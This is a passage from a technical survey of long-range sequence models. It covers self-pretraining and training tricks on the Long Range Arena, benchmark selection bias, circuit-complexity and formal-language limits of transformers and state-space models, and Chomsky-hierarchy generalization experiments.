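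Self-pretraining also made up for a lack of careful design. Amos and colleagues compared S4, which starts from the HiPPO matrix, with a much simpler linear recurrent network on four of the tasks. Without self-pretraining, the simple network averaged 55.0% from random weights, compared with 82.9% for the standard S4. With self-pretraining, it averaged 80.5% from random weights and 83.4% from a better starting point. The simple network could evidently learn from the inputs most of what S4's designers had built in.

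The filters that S4 learned in the first stage fit the structure of each task. On Path-X they had peaks at multiples of 128, the width of the image. On the film reviews they decayed faster than the HiPPO filters, which is consistent with the finding that a few bytes of context are nearly enough.

### What the first stage teaches a transformer

Self-pretraining by filling in gaps added 23 points on ListOps, but it isn't obvious why. The digits are random, so the rest of the expression rarely reveals a missing one. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on every task except Path-X and then examined how the trained networks worked internally.

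They got similar gains, from 40% to 56% on ListOps, 50% to 72% on images and 67% to 85% on Pathfinder. Next they trained transformers from scratch with the attention weights frozen at their random starting values. If training on labels teaches attention anything useful, freezing it should lower accuracy.

| Task | Normal training | Attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 40% | 40% |
| Text | 65% | 65% |
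| Retrieval | 78% | 78% |
| Image | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Pathfinder | 67.2% | 50.0% |

Attention learned nothing useful on four of the five tasks, and on images the network did better with random attention. The low transformer scores on these tasks are weak evidence of what attention can do, because it had hardly been trained. Some figures come from single runs, but Coser and colleagues repeated the image and Pathfinder experiments with five random initializations.

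They then tested which part of the pretrained network produced the gain. In a one-layer transformer, copying only the weights that produce the queries and keys, which determine how much each token attends to the others, raised image accuracy from 48.6% to 60.7%. Copying the whole pretrained network gave about the same accuracy, while copying everything except these weights gave 50.2%.

After the first stage, each token attended mostly to its neighbours. This pattern appeared even when the researchers fed in only position codes, so the network had learned to work out distance from them. Convolutions, S4 and MEGA have roughly this preference for nearby tokens from the start.

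Labels alone may fail to teach this because of how the classifier uses the outputs. The transformer averages its outputs over all $L$ positions before it classifies. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, and $X_j$ is that token's vector, then for a single attention layer the average is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}X_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_j\Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)X_j$$

The average depends only on the total attention that each token receives. All tokens receive the same total when every position spreads its attention evenly, and also, except near the two ends, when every position attends only to its neighbours. The classifier receives the same average either way, so training on its errors doesn't favour attending to neighbours. Training to fill in a hidden pixel does, because nearby pixels are the best guide to its value. Coser and colleagues prove a more general version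 of the averaging result for attention that starts out even. Their proof assumes one layer and attention that doesn't depend on the content, so it identifies one obstacle without ruling out others.

Not all of the benefit is specific to the task. Pretraining on Pathfinder drawings raised accuracy on photographs from 50% to 57%. Ten epochs of self-pretraining gave nearly the full gain on images and ListOps, but Pathfinder needed much longer. Its accuracy was 73% after 100 epochs, 77% after 150 and 85% after 200, so it may still have been rising.

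If transformers mainly lack a bias toward nearby tokens, designers can build one in. Zimerman and Wolf did this by shrinking attention scores as distance grows and then smoothing each row of attention weights. With no extra trainable weights, their transformer averaged above 70% on the benchmark, 12 points ahead of the best earlier transformer variant but well short of S4. Coser and colleagues also tested built-in biases, and on images the best one raised the accuracy of a model trained from scratch from 50% to about 60%. On Pathfinder, none raised accuracy by more than a point, and some left the model at chance. A fixed bias toward nearby tokens suits photographs, but following a path also requires linking distant pieces.

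The two groups disagree about why transformers did badly. Zimerman and Wolf argue that the models overfit, since large transformers reach nearly 100% when the evaluation examples are included in training, and a transformer layer can represent any state-space layer. Coser and colleagues point out that self-pretraining also improves training accuracy, which rose from 83% to 97% on Pathfinder. In the image results, the transformer trained from scratch got 88% of the training images right and 50% of the new ones. After self-pretraining it got 96% and 72%, so it fitted the training data better and its accuracy also dropped less on new images.

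### Position codes, shuffled lists and easier drawings

Miralles-González and colleagues matched the results of Amos and colleagues without a separate pretraining stage. They trained a rotary transformer on more varied examples.

The rotary code turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. For a pair of coordinates, with a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$,

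$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

where $R$ is a rotation. The score depends on the distance $n-m$ and not on the two positions separately. A rule such as "look 32 tokens back" therefore works everywhere in the sequence once the model has learned it, whereas a transformer with a separate learned code for each position has to learn it position by position.

The other changes differed by task:

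- For ListOps, the program shuffled the items in each list, moving inner lists as whole blocks. All four operators ignore order, so the answer stays the same, and a list of ten different items has more than 3.6 million orders.
- For Pathfinder, the benchmark's data come in three levels of difficulty, and researchers usually train only on the hardest. Miralles-González and colleagues trained on all three and cut the number of epochs from 200 to 67, which kept the number of training steps about the same. They still tested on the hardest images.
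- For photographs, they used standard image distortions.
- For the text tasks, the model learned to fill in hidden bytes at the same time as it learned the labels.

The table compares the full method with versions that lack the extra training techniques or use another position code.

| Task | Rotary, no extra techniques | Learned code | Fixed waves | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 58.8 | 67.9 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
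| Pathfinder | 67.1 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 96.3 |
| Text | 69.7 | 64.5 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval | 85.3 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| ListOps | 43.9 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 62.9 |
| Average | 65.0 | 69.5 | 80.3 | 85.7 |

On Pathfinder, the easier drawings accounted for most of the improvement. Even the learned position code, the weakest of the three, reached 90.5% with them, compared with 67.1% for the rotary transformer without them. On ListOps, shuffling and the rotary code were both needed to reach 62.9%. Shuffling with a fixed sinusoidal code gave 47.6%, and the rotary code without shuffling gave 43.9%. On the text tasks, a learned code was no better than the rotary transformer without the extra techniques.

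These techniques use knowledge about the tasks. Shuffling trains the model to treat order inside a list as irrelevant, which is part of what ListOps is meant to test, and the shuffling program needs the parse tree. The 62.9% is therefore a fair measure of what a transformer can reach with that help, but it overestimates what one would learn on its own.

MEGA, by contrast, did not benefit from the new techniques. It averaged 86.3% on the five tasks in the original paper and 85.2% with them. The same group also trained gMLP, which learns its long filters without the constraints that S4 puts on them. With the same techniques, gMLP averaged 86.0%, S4 84.2% and S5 84.6%. The group concludes that the constraints in state-space models made learning more efficient on these particular tasks, without adding any ability to use distant information. Their results support this for five of the six tasks,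 but they didn't have enough compute to run Path-X, where the sequences are 16 times longer.

### Learning from fewer examples

The old scores are still defensible. S4 and MEGA learned from labels alone what transformers needed extra examples or an extra training stage to learn, which is useful in the many fields where labelled data are scarce. Miralles-González and colleagues don't dispute this. They recommend standard training techniques against overfitting so that researchers can measure data efficiency separately from the ability to connect distant tokens.

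Self-pretraining also lengthens training. Coser and colleagues used 200 epochs for the first stage and 100 for the second. One epoch of ListOps took about 19 minutes on a high-end graphics card, so a full run took about 95 hours, compared with about 32 for the second stage alone. The extra time matters less for images and film reviews, where a short first stage was enough in the fixed-budget test of Amos and colleagues, but on Pathfinder most of the accuracy gain came late.

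Some gaps between the architectures also remain after pretraining. MEGA averages 88.2% on the benchmark, two points more than the self-pretrained transformer. After self-pretraining, S4 scored 96.5% and the transformer 91.5% on recordings of spoken commands with 16,000 samples each. On colour photographs, S4 scored 91.7% and the transformer 90.3%.

The gap depends heavily on the size of the model. Amos and colleagues trained both architectures on the benchmark's image task at five sizes, of which the table shows the smallest and the largest:

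| Weights | Transformer, scratch | S4, scratch | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 83.5 |
| 10 million | 77.9 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 88.7 |

After self-pretraining, S4 leads by nine points with 100,000 weights and by about two with 10 million. Its built-in preferences are therefore still useful to someone who has to run a small model on little data. But without self-pretraining, S4 doesn't learn everything it could from a small dataset. When Amos and colleagues cut the training sets to small fractions of their size, self-pretraining improved S4's accuracy by as much as 30%, far more than with the full data.

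Comparisons under a single training recipe are still informative. *Preconditioned Attention* uses an existing training protocol to train one efficient transformer with and without its proposed change, and the change helps on all five tasks. This is evidence that the change helps under that protocol, but the gain could shrink or vanish with self-pretraining.

### How the choice of tasks decides the winner

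Even with the training fixed, a ranking depends on which tasks go into the average. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) made this point about benchmarks in general in *The Benchmark Lottery*. One of their examples was the Long Range Arena, which Dehghani and Tay had built a year earlier. They recalculated the ranking of its eleven original models, leaving out one task at a time.

| Tasks in the average | Best model |
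|---|---|
| All | BigBird |
| Without text | BigBird |
| Without retrieval | BigBird |
| Without ListOps | Sparse Transformer |
| Without Pathfinder | Transformer |

Four different models won the five tasks, often by tiny margins. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer, the Performer and BigBird all average 59.8%. BigBird leads the other two by nearly four points in the full ranking only because it scored 36% on ListOps, while they scored 17% and 18%. If the label counts explain those scores, BigBird came top in 2020 largely because it had learned to use the outermost operator.

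The same effect appears in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible choices of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one choice, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the order of the top three. They call this task selection bias, meaning that some methods look superior because they happen to suit the tasks a research community has settled on.

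Averages are also biased, because tasks with more room for improvement have more influence on them. S4 scored 96.4% on Path-X, where every earlier model was at chance, and this adds 7.7 points to its six-task average compared with a chance score. Dehghani and colleagues discuss alternatives such as ranking the models on each task and averaging the ranks, which keeps one large jump from dominating the average but also hides its size.

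They also warn about reusing test data. Each new model builds on what earlier models scored on the same test set, so the designs gradually adapt to it. Studies of reused test sets in image recognition and machine-learning competitions have found less overfitting than the theory allows, but it could still occur on the Long Range Arena. Coser and colleagues follow earlier work in evaluating a model on the public held-out examples throughout training and reporting its best accuracy. The best of many measurements partly reflects luck, and the leading models are now only a point or two apart.

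## What can be proved about nesting and connectedness

Better training can raise a low score, as self-pretraining did for transformers on the Long Range Arena, but it can't help if a proof shows that no setting of the weights solves the task. Such proofs rest on assumptions, however, and most of them concern inputs of unlimited length, which no benchmark has.

### Languages and the memory they need

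In this field a language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises it if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages by the kind of rules that generate them. Three of his classes matter here, and each contains the one above it in the table.

| Class | Example language | Example string | Memory that is enough to recognise it |
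|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | an even number of a's | `aaaa` | a fixed number of states |
| Context-free | some a's, then equally many b's | `aaabbb` | a stack |
| Context-sensitive | equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order | `aabbcc` | space in proportion to the input |

Each rule of a context-free grammar replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. Dyck languages, the sets of correctly matched bracket strings, have very short context-free grammars. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket and contains strings such as `(()())`. Dyck-2 has two kinds, and its grammar lets the symbol S become nothing, SS, (S) or [S]. To produce `([])`, S becomes (S), then ([S]), then ([]). Dyck-2 also contains `([]())` but not `([)]`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each kind but nests them incorrectly.

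A machine that reads a Dyck-2 string from left to right has to remember which brackets are open, and in what order. If the nesting depth is at most 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible lists of open brackets, so 15 states are enough, plus one for strings that can no longer be valid. A Dyck language with any fixed limit on depth is therefore regular.

If nesting depth is unlimited, no fixed number of states is enough. With two types of bracket, there are $2^n$ different strings of $n$ opening brackets, and each needs its own sequence of closing brackets. The machine therefore needs a separate state for each string, as it would to copy the string, and this takes at least $n$ bits of memory. A stack provides them by growing with the depth. Dyck-1 needs much less memory because only the number of open brackets matters, and 20 bits are enough to count to a million.

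The same reasoning applies to ListOps. Tracking each open MAX, MIN or SM takes about five bits, so a limit of five levels of nesting makes the number of states finite, at about 25 million. The number also stays finite with MED if the lists have a maximum length.

### ListOps as a question about circuits

A transformer doesn't read from left to right. It processes all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers, so the number of parallel steps matters more than the amount of memory. Complexity theorists study this with circuits, networks of logic gates whose depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes matter for ListOps:

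- $NC^1$ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026), in *Topology inside NC¹*, give an equivalent definition, as the functions that Boolean formulas of polynomial size can express.
- $TC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve at a constant depth, if they may use threshold gates. A threshold gate adds up any number of weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is large enough.

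To place ListOps among these classes, let the digit 0 stand for false and 9 for true. MIN then acts as AND, because the minimum of several such digits is 9 only if all of them are 9, and MAX acts as OR. The formula "(true AND false) OR true" becomes `[MAX [MIN 9 0 ] 9 ]`, which equals 9. MIN and MAX work the same way if 1 stands for true instead of 9, and ListOps can then also express NOT, as `[MIN [SM x 9 ] 1 ]`. If x is 0, the sum is 9 and the minimum is 1. If x is 1, the sum is 10, which SM reduces to 0 because it adds modulo 10, so the minimum is 0.

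Anything that can evaluate ListOps expressions of every depth can also evaluate any Boolean formula. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for $NC^1$, meaning that the problem is in $NC^1$ and every other problem in the class translates easily into it. If threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size could evaluate arbitrary ListOps expressions, $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ would be the same class.

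*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reviews the results that place transformers in $TC^0$. An attention layer computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the sums and divisions in constant depth, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs only a constant-depth circuit. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved membership in $TC^0$ in 2022 for a simplified form of attention, and later work extended the proof to the standard softmax.

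It follows that a transformer can't evaluate every ListOps expression, under five assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the input grows.
- The numbers inside the network have a precision that grows at most as the logarithm of the input length. With constant precision, transformers are weaker still.
- The model answers in a single pass. One that writes out intermediate steps falls outside the result.
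- The nesting depth has no limit.
- $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ are different classes.

The fourth assumption fails for every ListOps dataset. If expressions have at most five levels, a network can evaluate all the innermost lists in parallel, then the lists around them, and so on. Each level takes a constant number of steps, so a transformer with enough layers for five levels could evaluate the whole expression. The theorem doesn't explain why the transformers of 2020 scored 37% on long ListOps, since they could get roughly that score from the outermost operator alone.

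The fifth assumption still appears to be unproved. In September 2026, Allender and colleagues noted that researchers couldn't rule out that every problem solvable in exponential time can be solved by constant-depth circuits of AND gates, OR gates and gates that count modulo a composite number such as 6. Threshold circuits can imitate such counting gates, so a proof that $TC^0$ is smaller than $NC^1$ would have ruled this out, at least in the version of the question that allows a separately designed circuit for each input length.

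Altabaa and colleagues still treated the separation as a conjecture in October. AI systems have settled several old problems in complexity theory since shortly before then, so its status could change quickly. None of the forty groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title about it. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

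### Attention and brackets

Recognising brackets is easier than evaluating what they contain. Threshold circuits can recognise even Dyck-2 with unlimited depth, so the circuit argument gives no reason to expect transformers to fail there. Michael Hahn's 2020 paper *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* used a different argument to show that a transformer can't model unlimited Dyck-2, or parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), unless its number of layers or heads grows with the input length.

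Hahn studied two kinds of attention, including hard attention, in which each head reads from exactly one position. For hard attention, he showed that fixing a small part of a long input can make the heads read mostly from that part. Some of the remaining symbols then have no effect on the output, even though changing one of them changes the right answer.

Soft attention takes a weighted average over all positions. If the attention scores stay within fixed limits, no token's weight can be much larger than $1/n$ in an input of $n$ tokens. With even attention over 1,000 tokens, changing one symbol moves the average by about a thousandth of the difference between the two symbols' vectors. As the input grows, the outputs for a valid string and an invalid one that differ by one symbol get closer together, and the network's confidence in either answer approaches 50%.

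The soft-attention result does not rule out correct decisions, because even a tiny difference can fall on the correct side of the decision threshold. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built by hand a transformer that decides parity correctly at every length, using layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, to enlarge the shrinking differences. The obstacle is therefore partly the small numerical margin, which may be harder for training to overcome than for a human designer.

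Shunyu Yao and three colleagues replied to Hahn in 2021 with *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. They argued that Dyck languages with a maximum depth $D$ are the more relevant case, because sentences in natural languages rarely nest deeply. They constructed a hard-attention transformer with $D+1$ layers that recognises such a language, and a soft-attention transformer with two layers that generates it, meaning that it predicts which brackets may come next.

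The two-layer construction works because depth identifies the partner of a closing bracket. The first layer calculates how many brackets are open at each position, and the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `([]`, one bracket is open, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so a round closing bracket may follow. The memory per token grows only with the logarithm of the number of bracket kinds, because the network can look back at the input instead of keeping a stack.

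Hahn's and Yao's results are consistent, because Hahn's is about unlimited depth and Yao's is about limited depth, where the language is regular and needs no stack. The dispute is over which case matters for natural language, and Yao's argument seems stronger.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) gives size bounds for a broader class of grammars than those for brackets. These grammars have no recursive rules, so a symbol never reappears inside its own expansion. Every path from the top of a parse tree to a word has the same length, $d$, and all the rules for a given symbol produce the same number of parts.

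They construct a transformer that predicts the next word for any such grammar. Its lower layers identify small phrases and its higher layers combine them. The number of layers grows in proportion to $d$, and the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of rules. A large enough network could also memorise the whole language, since without recursion the language is finite, but the number of neurons would grow exponentially.

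However, the number of tree shapes can be a serious limitation. If every node above the words can have two or three children, there are 2 shapes of height one, 12 of height two, 1,872 of height three and about 6.6 billion of height four. The bound is useful for grammars in which a few shapes cover many sentences, unlike ListOps, where the length of every list varies. The attention in this construction also depends only on position, not content, which simplifies the proof but makes the network less like a real transformer.

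### What state-space models can recognise

The limits of state-space models depend largely on the matrix that updates their fixed-size state. In 2024 William Merrill and colleagues proved that, like transformers, models with a fixed matrix, such as S4, can compute only functions in $TC^0$. The same is true of Mamba-type models, which multiply each number in the state by its own token-dependent factor. Neither kind can evaluate arbitrary ListOps expressions if $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ.

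Merrill and colleagues also showed that a model with no restriction on its matrices can recognise every regular language. Some regular languages are hard to process in parallel even though they need little memory. Tracking five cups as they are repeatedly swapped takes only 120 states, one for each arrangement. Yet this problem, multiplying a string of permutations of five objects, is complete for $NC^1$, as David Barrington proved in 1989. A recurrent network can solve it step by step, but a transformer of fixed depth can't unless $TC^0 = NC^1$.

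Yash Sarrof and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that models of the Mamba type recognise all the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that involve the order of events but no counting in cycles. Under certain restrictions, they are the only regular languages such models recognise. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, extended this result. They translated formulas about the past, such as "b has held ever since a occurred", into state-space models layer by layer, and proved the following:

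| Update of the state | Fixed precision | Precision growing with the logarithm of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Separate factors that depend on the token, as in Mamba | all star-free languages, but not "an even number of a's" | also counting, as in equal runs of a's, b's and c's |
| One fixed matrix, as in S4 | simple patterns of order, plus position modulo any fixed number | also counting |
| Layers of both kinds | every regular language in $AC^0$ ($TC^0$ without threshold gates) | not stated here |

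The model can't tell an even number of a's from an odd number because its state can't alternate. Every a is the same token, so each number in the state follows the same rule at every step, $h_t=\alpha h_{t-1}+\beta$, where $\alpha$ can't be negative. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. They can only move in one direction, and at fixed precision they eventually stop changing. With $\alpha=-1$, which the definition rules out, the values would alternate 1, 0, 1, 0.

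ListOps poses the same obstacle even without nesting. The sum modulo 10 of a list of 1s repeats every ten items, so a fixed-precision Mamba-type model can't compute it for every length.

A fixed matrix can make a two-number state alternate by swapping the numbers at each step, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again. A matrix that cycles through 32 numbers tracks position modulo 32, which is the column of a pixel in a flattened 32-by-32 image. This may partly explain why S4 and the LRU beat Mamba by twenty points or more on the benchmark's two image tasks. But the theorem is about what the models can represent, and the difference in scores could also come from how they train.

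The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to difficulty here. With enough precision, a Mamba-type model can recognise the context-sensitive language of equal runs of a's, b's and c's by checking their order and comparing the three counts. But at fixed precision, the same kind of model can't recognise one of the simplest regular languages.

### Dividing the work in hybrid models

Hybrid models mix attention layers with state-space layers. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved that on some tasks each kind of layer makes up for a limitation of the other. In their version of selective copying, the model has to find the most recent number in a long string and output the token that many places back.

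A pure state-space model can easily store the latest number, but if it might have to copy any of the last $m$ tokens, it must store them all. Cooper and colleagues show, for a family of tasks, that the total number of state bits across all layers must grow in proportion to $m$. Adding layers doesn't avoid this, because a stack of state-space layers behaves like one layer with a larger state.

Attention can easily look back $m$ places, but models for long inputs often restrict it to a window of recent tokens. If the latest number lies $R$ tokens back, the windows of all layers together must add up to at least $R$ for the information to arrive. The hybrid uses a state-space layer to carry the number forward and an attention layer to fetch the token. For this task and a form of recall, its size grows only with the logarithm of the task size, and its working memory grows more slowly than the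 input. In experiments on selective copying, trained hybrids matched or outperformed pure models with six times as many weights.

### Connected figures

The oldest impossibility result of this kind is about images. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked whether a perceptron could tell if a drawing is one connected piece. Their perceptron adds up the weighted yes-or-no outputs of many detectors and compares the total with a threshold $\theta$. They first considered detectors that each receive input from only a region of limited size.

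Three long horizontal lines are enough for the argument. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line.

| Left stroke joins | Right stroke joins | One piece? |
|---|---|---|
| top and middle | top and middle | no |
| top and middle | middle and bottom | yes |
| middle and bottom | top and middle | yes |
| middle and bottom | middle and bottom | no |

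If the lines are long enough, no detector sees both ends. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the total votes from the detectors at the left end for its two versions, $R_0$ and $R_1$ the same for the right end, and $M$ the votes from everywhere else. The perceptron must satisfy

$$L_0+R_1+M\ge\theta,\qquad L_1+R_0+M\ge\theta$$

$$L_0+R_0+M<\theta,\qquad L_1+R_1+M<\theta$$

Adding up the first line shows that $L_0+L_1+R_0+R_1+2M$ is at least $2\theta$, but adding up the second shows that it is less than $2\theta$. So no choice of weights works, however many detectors there are.

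Minsky and Papert also considered detectors that may look anywhere in the image but only at a limited number of pixels each. They proved that no fixed limit is enough for images of every size.

The short-filter networks of Miralles-González and colleagues come close to the first kind of perceptron, because they classify an average of vectors that each depend on a limited window. If the classifier is linear, its score is a sum of terms that each depend on one window, and the proof applies to drawings that extend well beyond the window. Their failure on Pathfinder is what Minsky and Papert would have predicted. The proof doesn't apply to networks with more steps, such as the hGRU, which can pass information along the curve.

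The Pathfinder task is to decide whether a path joins two particular points, a problem theorists call reachability. It is easier to study on a graph, with the dashes as nodes and the links between neighbouring dashes as edges. In 2005 Omer Reingold showed that an algorithm can decide reachability in undirected graphs with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the graph's size. However, the algorithm goes over the input many times, which a recurrent network that reads the pixels once can't do.

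The number of parallel steps is the greater difficulty for transformers. A network can find paths by recording which nodes are one link apart, then repeatedly joining pairs of paths to cover two links, then four, then eight. A path of 14 dashes has 13 links and takes four rounds of joining, and a path a thousand times longer takes ten more. The number of rounds grows slowly with path length, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

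*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites a 2009 result by Eric Allender and colleagues that connectivity in mazes is hard for $NC^1$. Under the conjecture that $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ, which the ListOps argument also relies on, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve mazes of every size. As with ListOps, the theorem does not apply when the image size is fixed.

### Seven theories tested on the same tasks

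These theorems make different simplifying assumptions, so they can give conflicting predictions about which tasks are easy for a transformer. Altabaa and colleagues collected seven theories, worked out what each predicts for 19 tasks, and trained transformers to see which predictions held. They proved the results they needed that were missing from the literature. Their tasks include brackets, reachability, parity, majority (whether at least half of the bits are 1) and several kinds of lookup.

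The first experiment trained and tested four-layer transformers on inputs of the same size, up to 256. The second trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. In the third, pretrained language models answered without intermediate reasoning. A task counted as easy if the best model stayed above 90% on a scale where chance is 0%.

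The table gives the number of correct predictions for each theory. The last row is a baseline that labels every task hard.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Same sizes (19 tasks) | Larger sizes (16 tasks) | Pretrained (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each head reads one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | each head reads one position, earlier or later | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | threshold circuits of constant depth | 10 | 8 | 4 |
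| C-RASP | each position counts the earlier positions that meet a condition | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | machines exchange short messages in rounds and compute freely in between | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | a short summary of the past plus a few selected tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | tasks are hard if changing one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

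C-RASP does best in the first two experiments. TC⁰ and MPC do worse than the baseline in all three, because they predict that 17 of the 19 tasks are easy. They describe what a transformer might be able to do, so a prediction of "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of "hard" were right much more often than predictions of "easy". On the pretrained models, no theory does better than the baseline.

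For nesting and connectedness, the predictions and results were as follows. The sensitivity theory doesn't apply to these tasks.

| Task | Theories that predict "easy" | Same sizes | Larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, limited depth | all six | easy | hard |
| Dyck-2, limited depth | all six | easy | hard |
| Dyck-1, unlimited depth | TC⁰, MPC, C-RASP | hard | easy |
| Dyck-2, unlimited depth | TC⁰, MPC | hard | hard |
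| Reachability, directed or undirected | none | hard | hard |

The results for limited depth support Yao and colleagues' claims about what transformers can learn, but the solutions found in training mostly didn't work on longer strings. With unlimited depth, the models learned strings of up to 64 bracket pairs but not longer ones.

A theory can be right that a model will fail but wrong about why. The transformers failed at reachability even on graphs with eight nodes, where no theorem about growing inputs applies. Parity is a clearer example. A model of this size could memorise the answers for all 256 eight-bit strings, but after training on 65,536 examples, the models were right on only 50% to 59% of their training data. The failure therefore can't be due to transformers being unable to represent parity, which is the explanation in several theories. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity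 theory comes closest to the real cause, since it is about learning. Such a complete failure on so small a problem also suggests that the training set-up played a part.

Some wrong predictions can be traced to a specific simplification. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO predict that majority is hard because they let each position read only a few others. The transformers learned majority and generalized to longer inputs, which they could do by averaging over all positions.

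C-RASP allows averaging but has no way for a token to select which other tokens it attends to. It therefore predicts that transformers will fail on a task where the model must find the previous occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. For `d a c d`, the answer is `a`. The transformers learned this task too, and some of them handled inputs eight times longer than those in training. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that, on a related family of lookup tasks with a size parameter $m$, one softmax attention head needs width proportional to $m$, while a C-RASP program needs size at least about $2^m/m$.

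Dyck-1 with unlimited depth comes closest to a direct match between a theorem and a trained network. A short C-RASP program solves it at every length by counting brackets, and translates directly into a transformer. Only one training run, across all combinations of model size, position code and random initialization, learned a solution that worked up to 256 bracket pairs. Like the transformer that the C-RASP program describes, that model had no position code.

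## Small unit tests: formal languages, stacks and state tracking

An experiment can't cover strings of every length, as a proof can, so researchers train a network on short strings and test it on much longer ones. A network that has memorised its training strings, or found a rule that only fits short ones, should fail this test.

### Fifteen tasks sorted by language class

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the hierarchy. Each network read a string and had to output either another string, such as the input reversed, or a single symbol, as in parity. The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500. A network's score was the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths. They reported the best score over ten random initializations and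 all the settings tried, and counted 90% or more as success.

Two of the five architectures were recurrent networks with extra memory. One could push vectors onto a stack and pop them off, and the other could write on a tape and move along it in both directions. The transformer scores are the best from five position encodings. Chance is 20% for arithmetic and sorting and 50% for the other tasks in the table.

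| Class | Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | are the first and last symbols equal? | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Context-free | reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Context-free | arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
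| Context-sensitive | write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Context-sensitive | binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Context-sensitive | binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Context-sensitive | sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Scores depend mostly on the type of memory a network has. The plain recurrent network solved only the regular tasks. A network with a stack also solved reversal and bracketed arithmetic, and one with a tape also solved copying and addition. Bracketed arithmetic is the closest of these tasks to ListOps. Delétang and colleagues examined a stack network that had learned it and found that the network pushed its running result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed.

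The LSTM and the transformer don't fit the pattern. Both succeeded at sorting, which is formally context-sensitive but can be done by counting how often each of the five symbols occurs. The transformer failed three of the four regular tasks, and the one it solved requires comparing only two symbols.

Delétang and colleagues suspect that position codes cause the transformers' failure on longer strings. The first-layer activations on strings of length 150 looked completely different from those on strings of length 40, so later layers received inputs unlike any in training. The transformers could fit the training strings, but more training data did not help them generalize. Delétang and colleagues caution that a failure only means that their training procedure found no solution.

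### Testing recognition directly

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies sets of strings, but reversing a string is a mapping from one string to another. Any string of a's and b's is both a valid input and a valid output, so both sets are regular and only the mapping between them needs a stack. Delétang and colleagues knew this, but chose mappings because it is hard to build a good set of strings outside a language for training a classifier.

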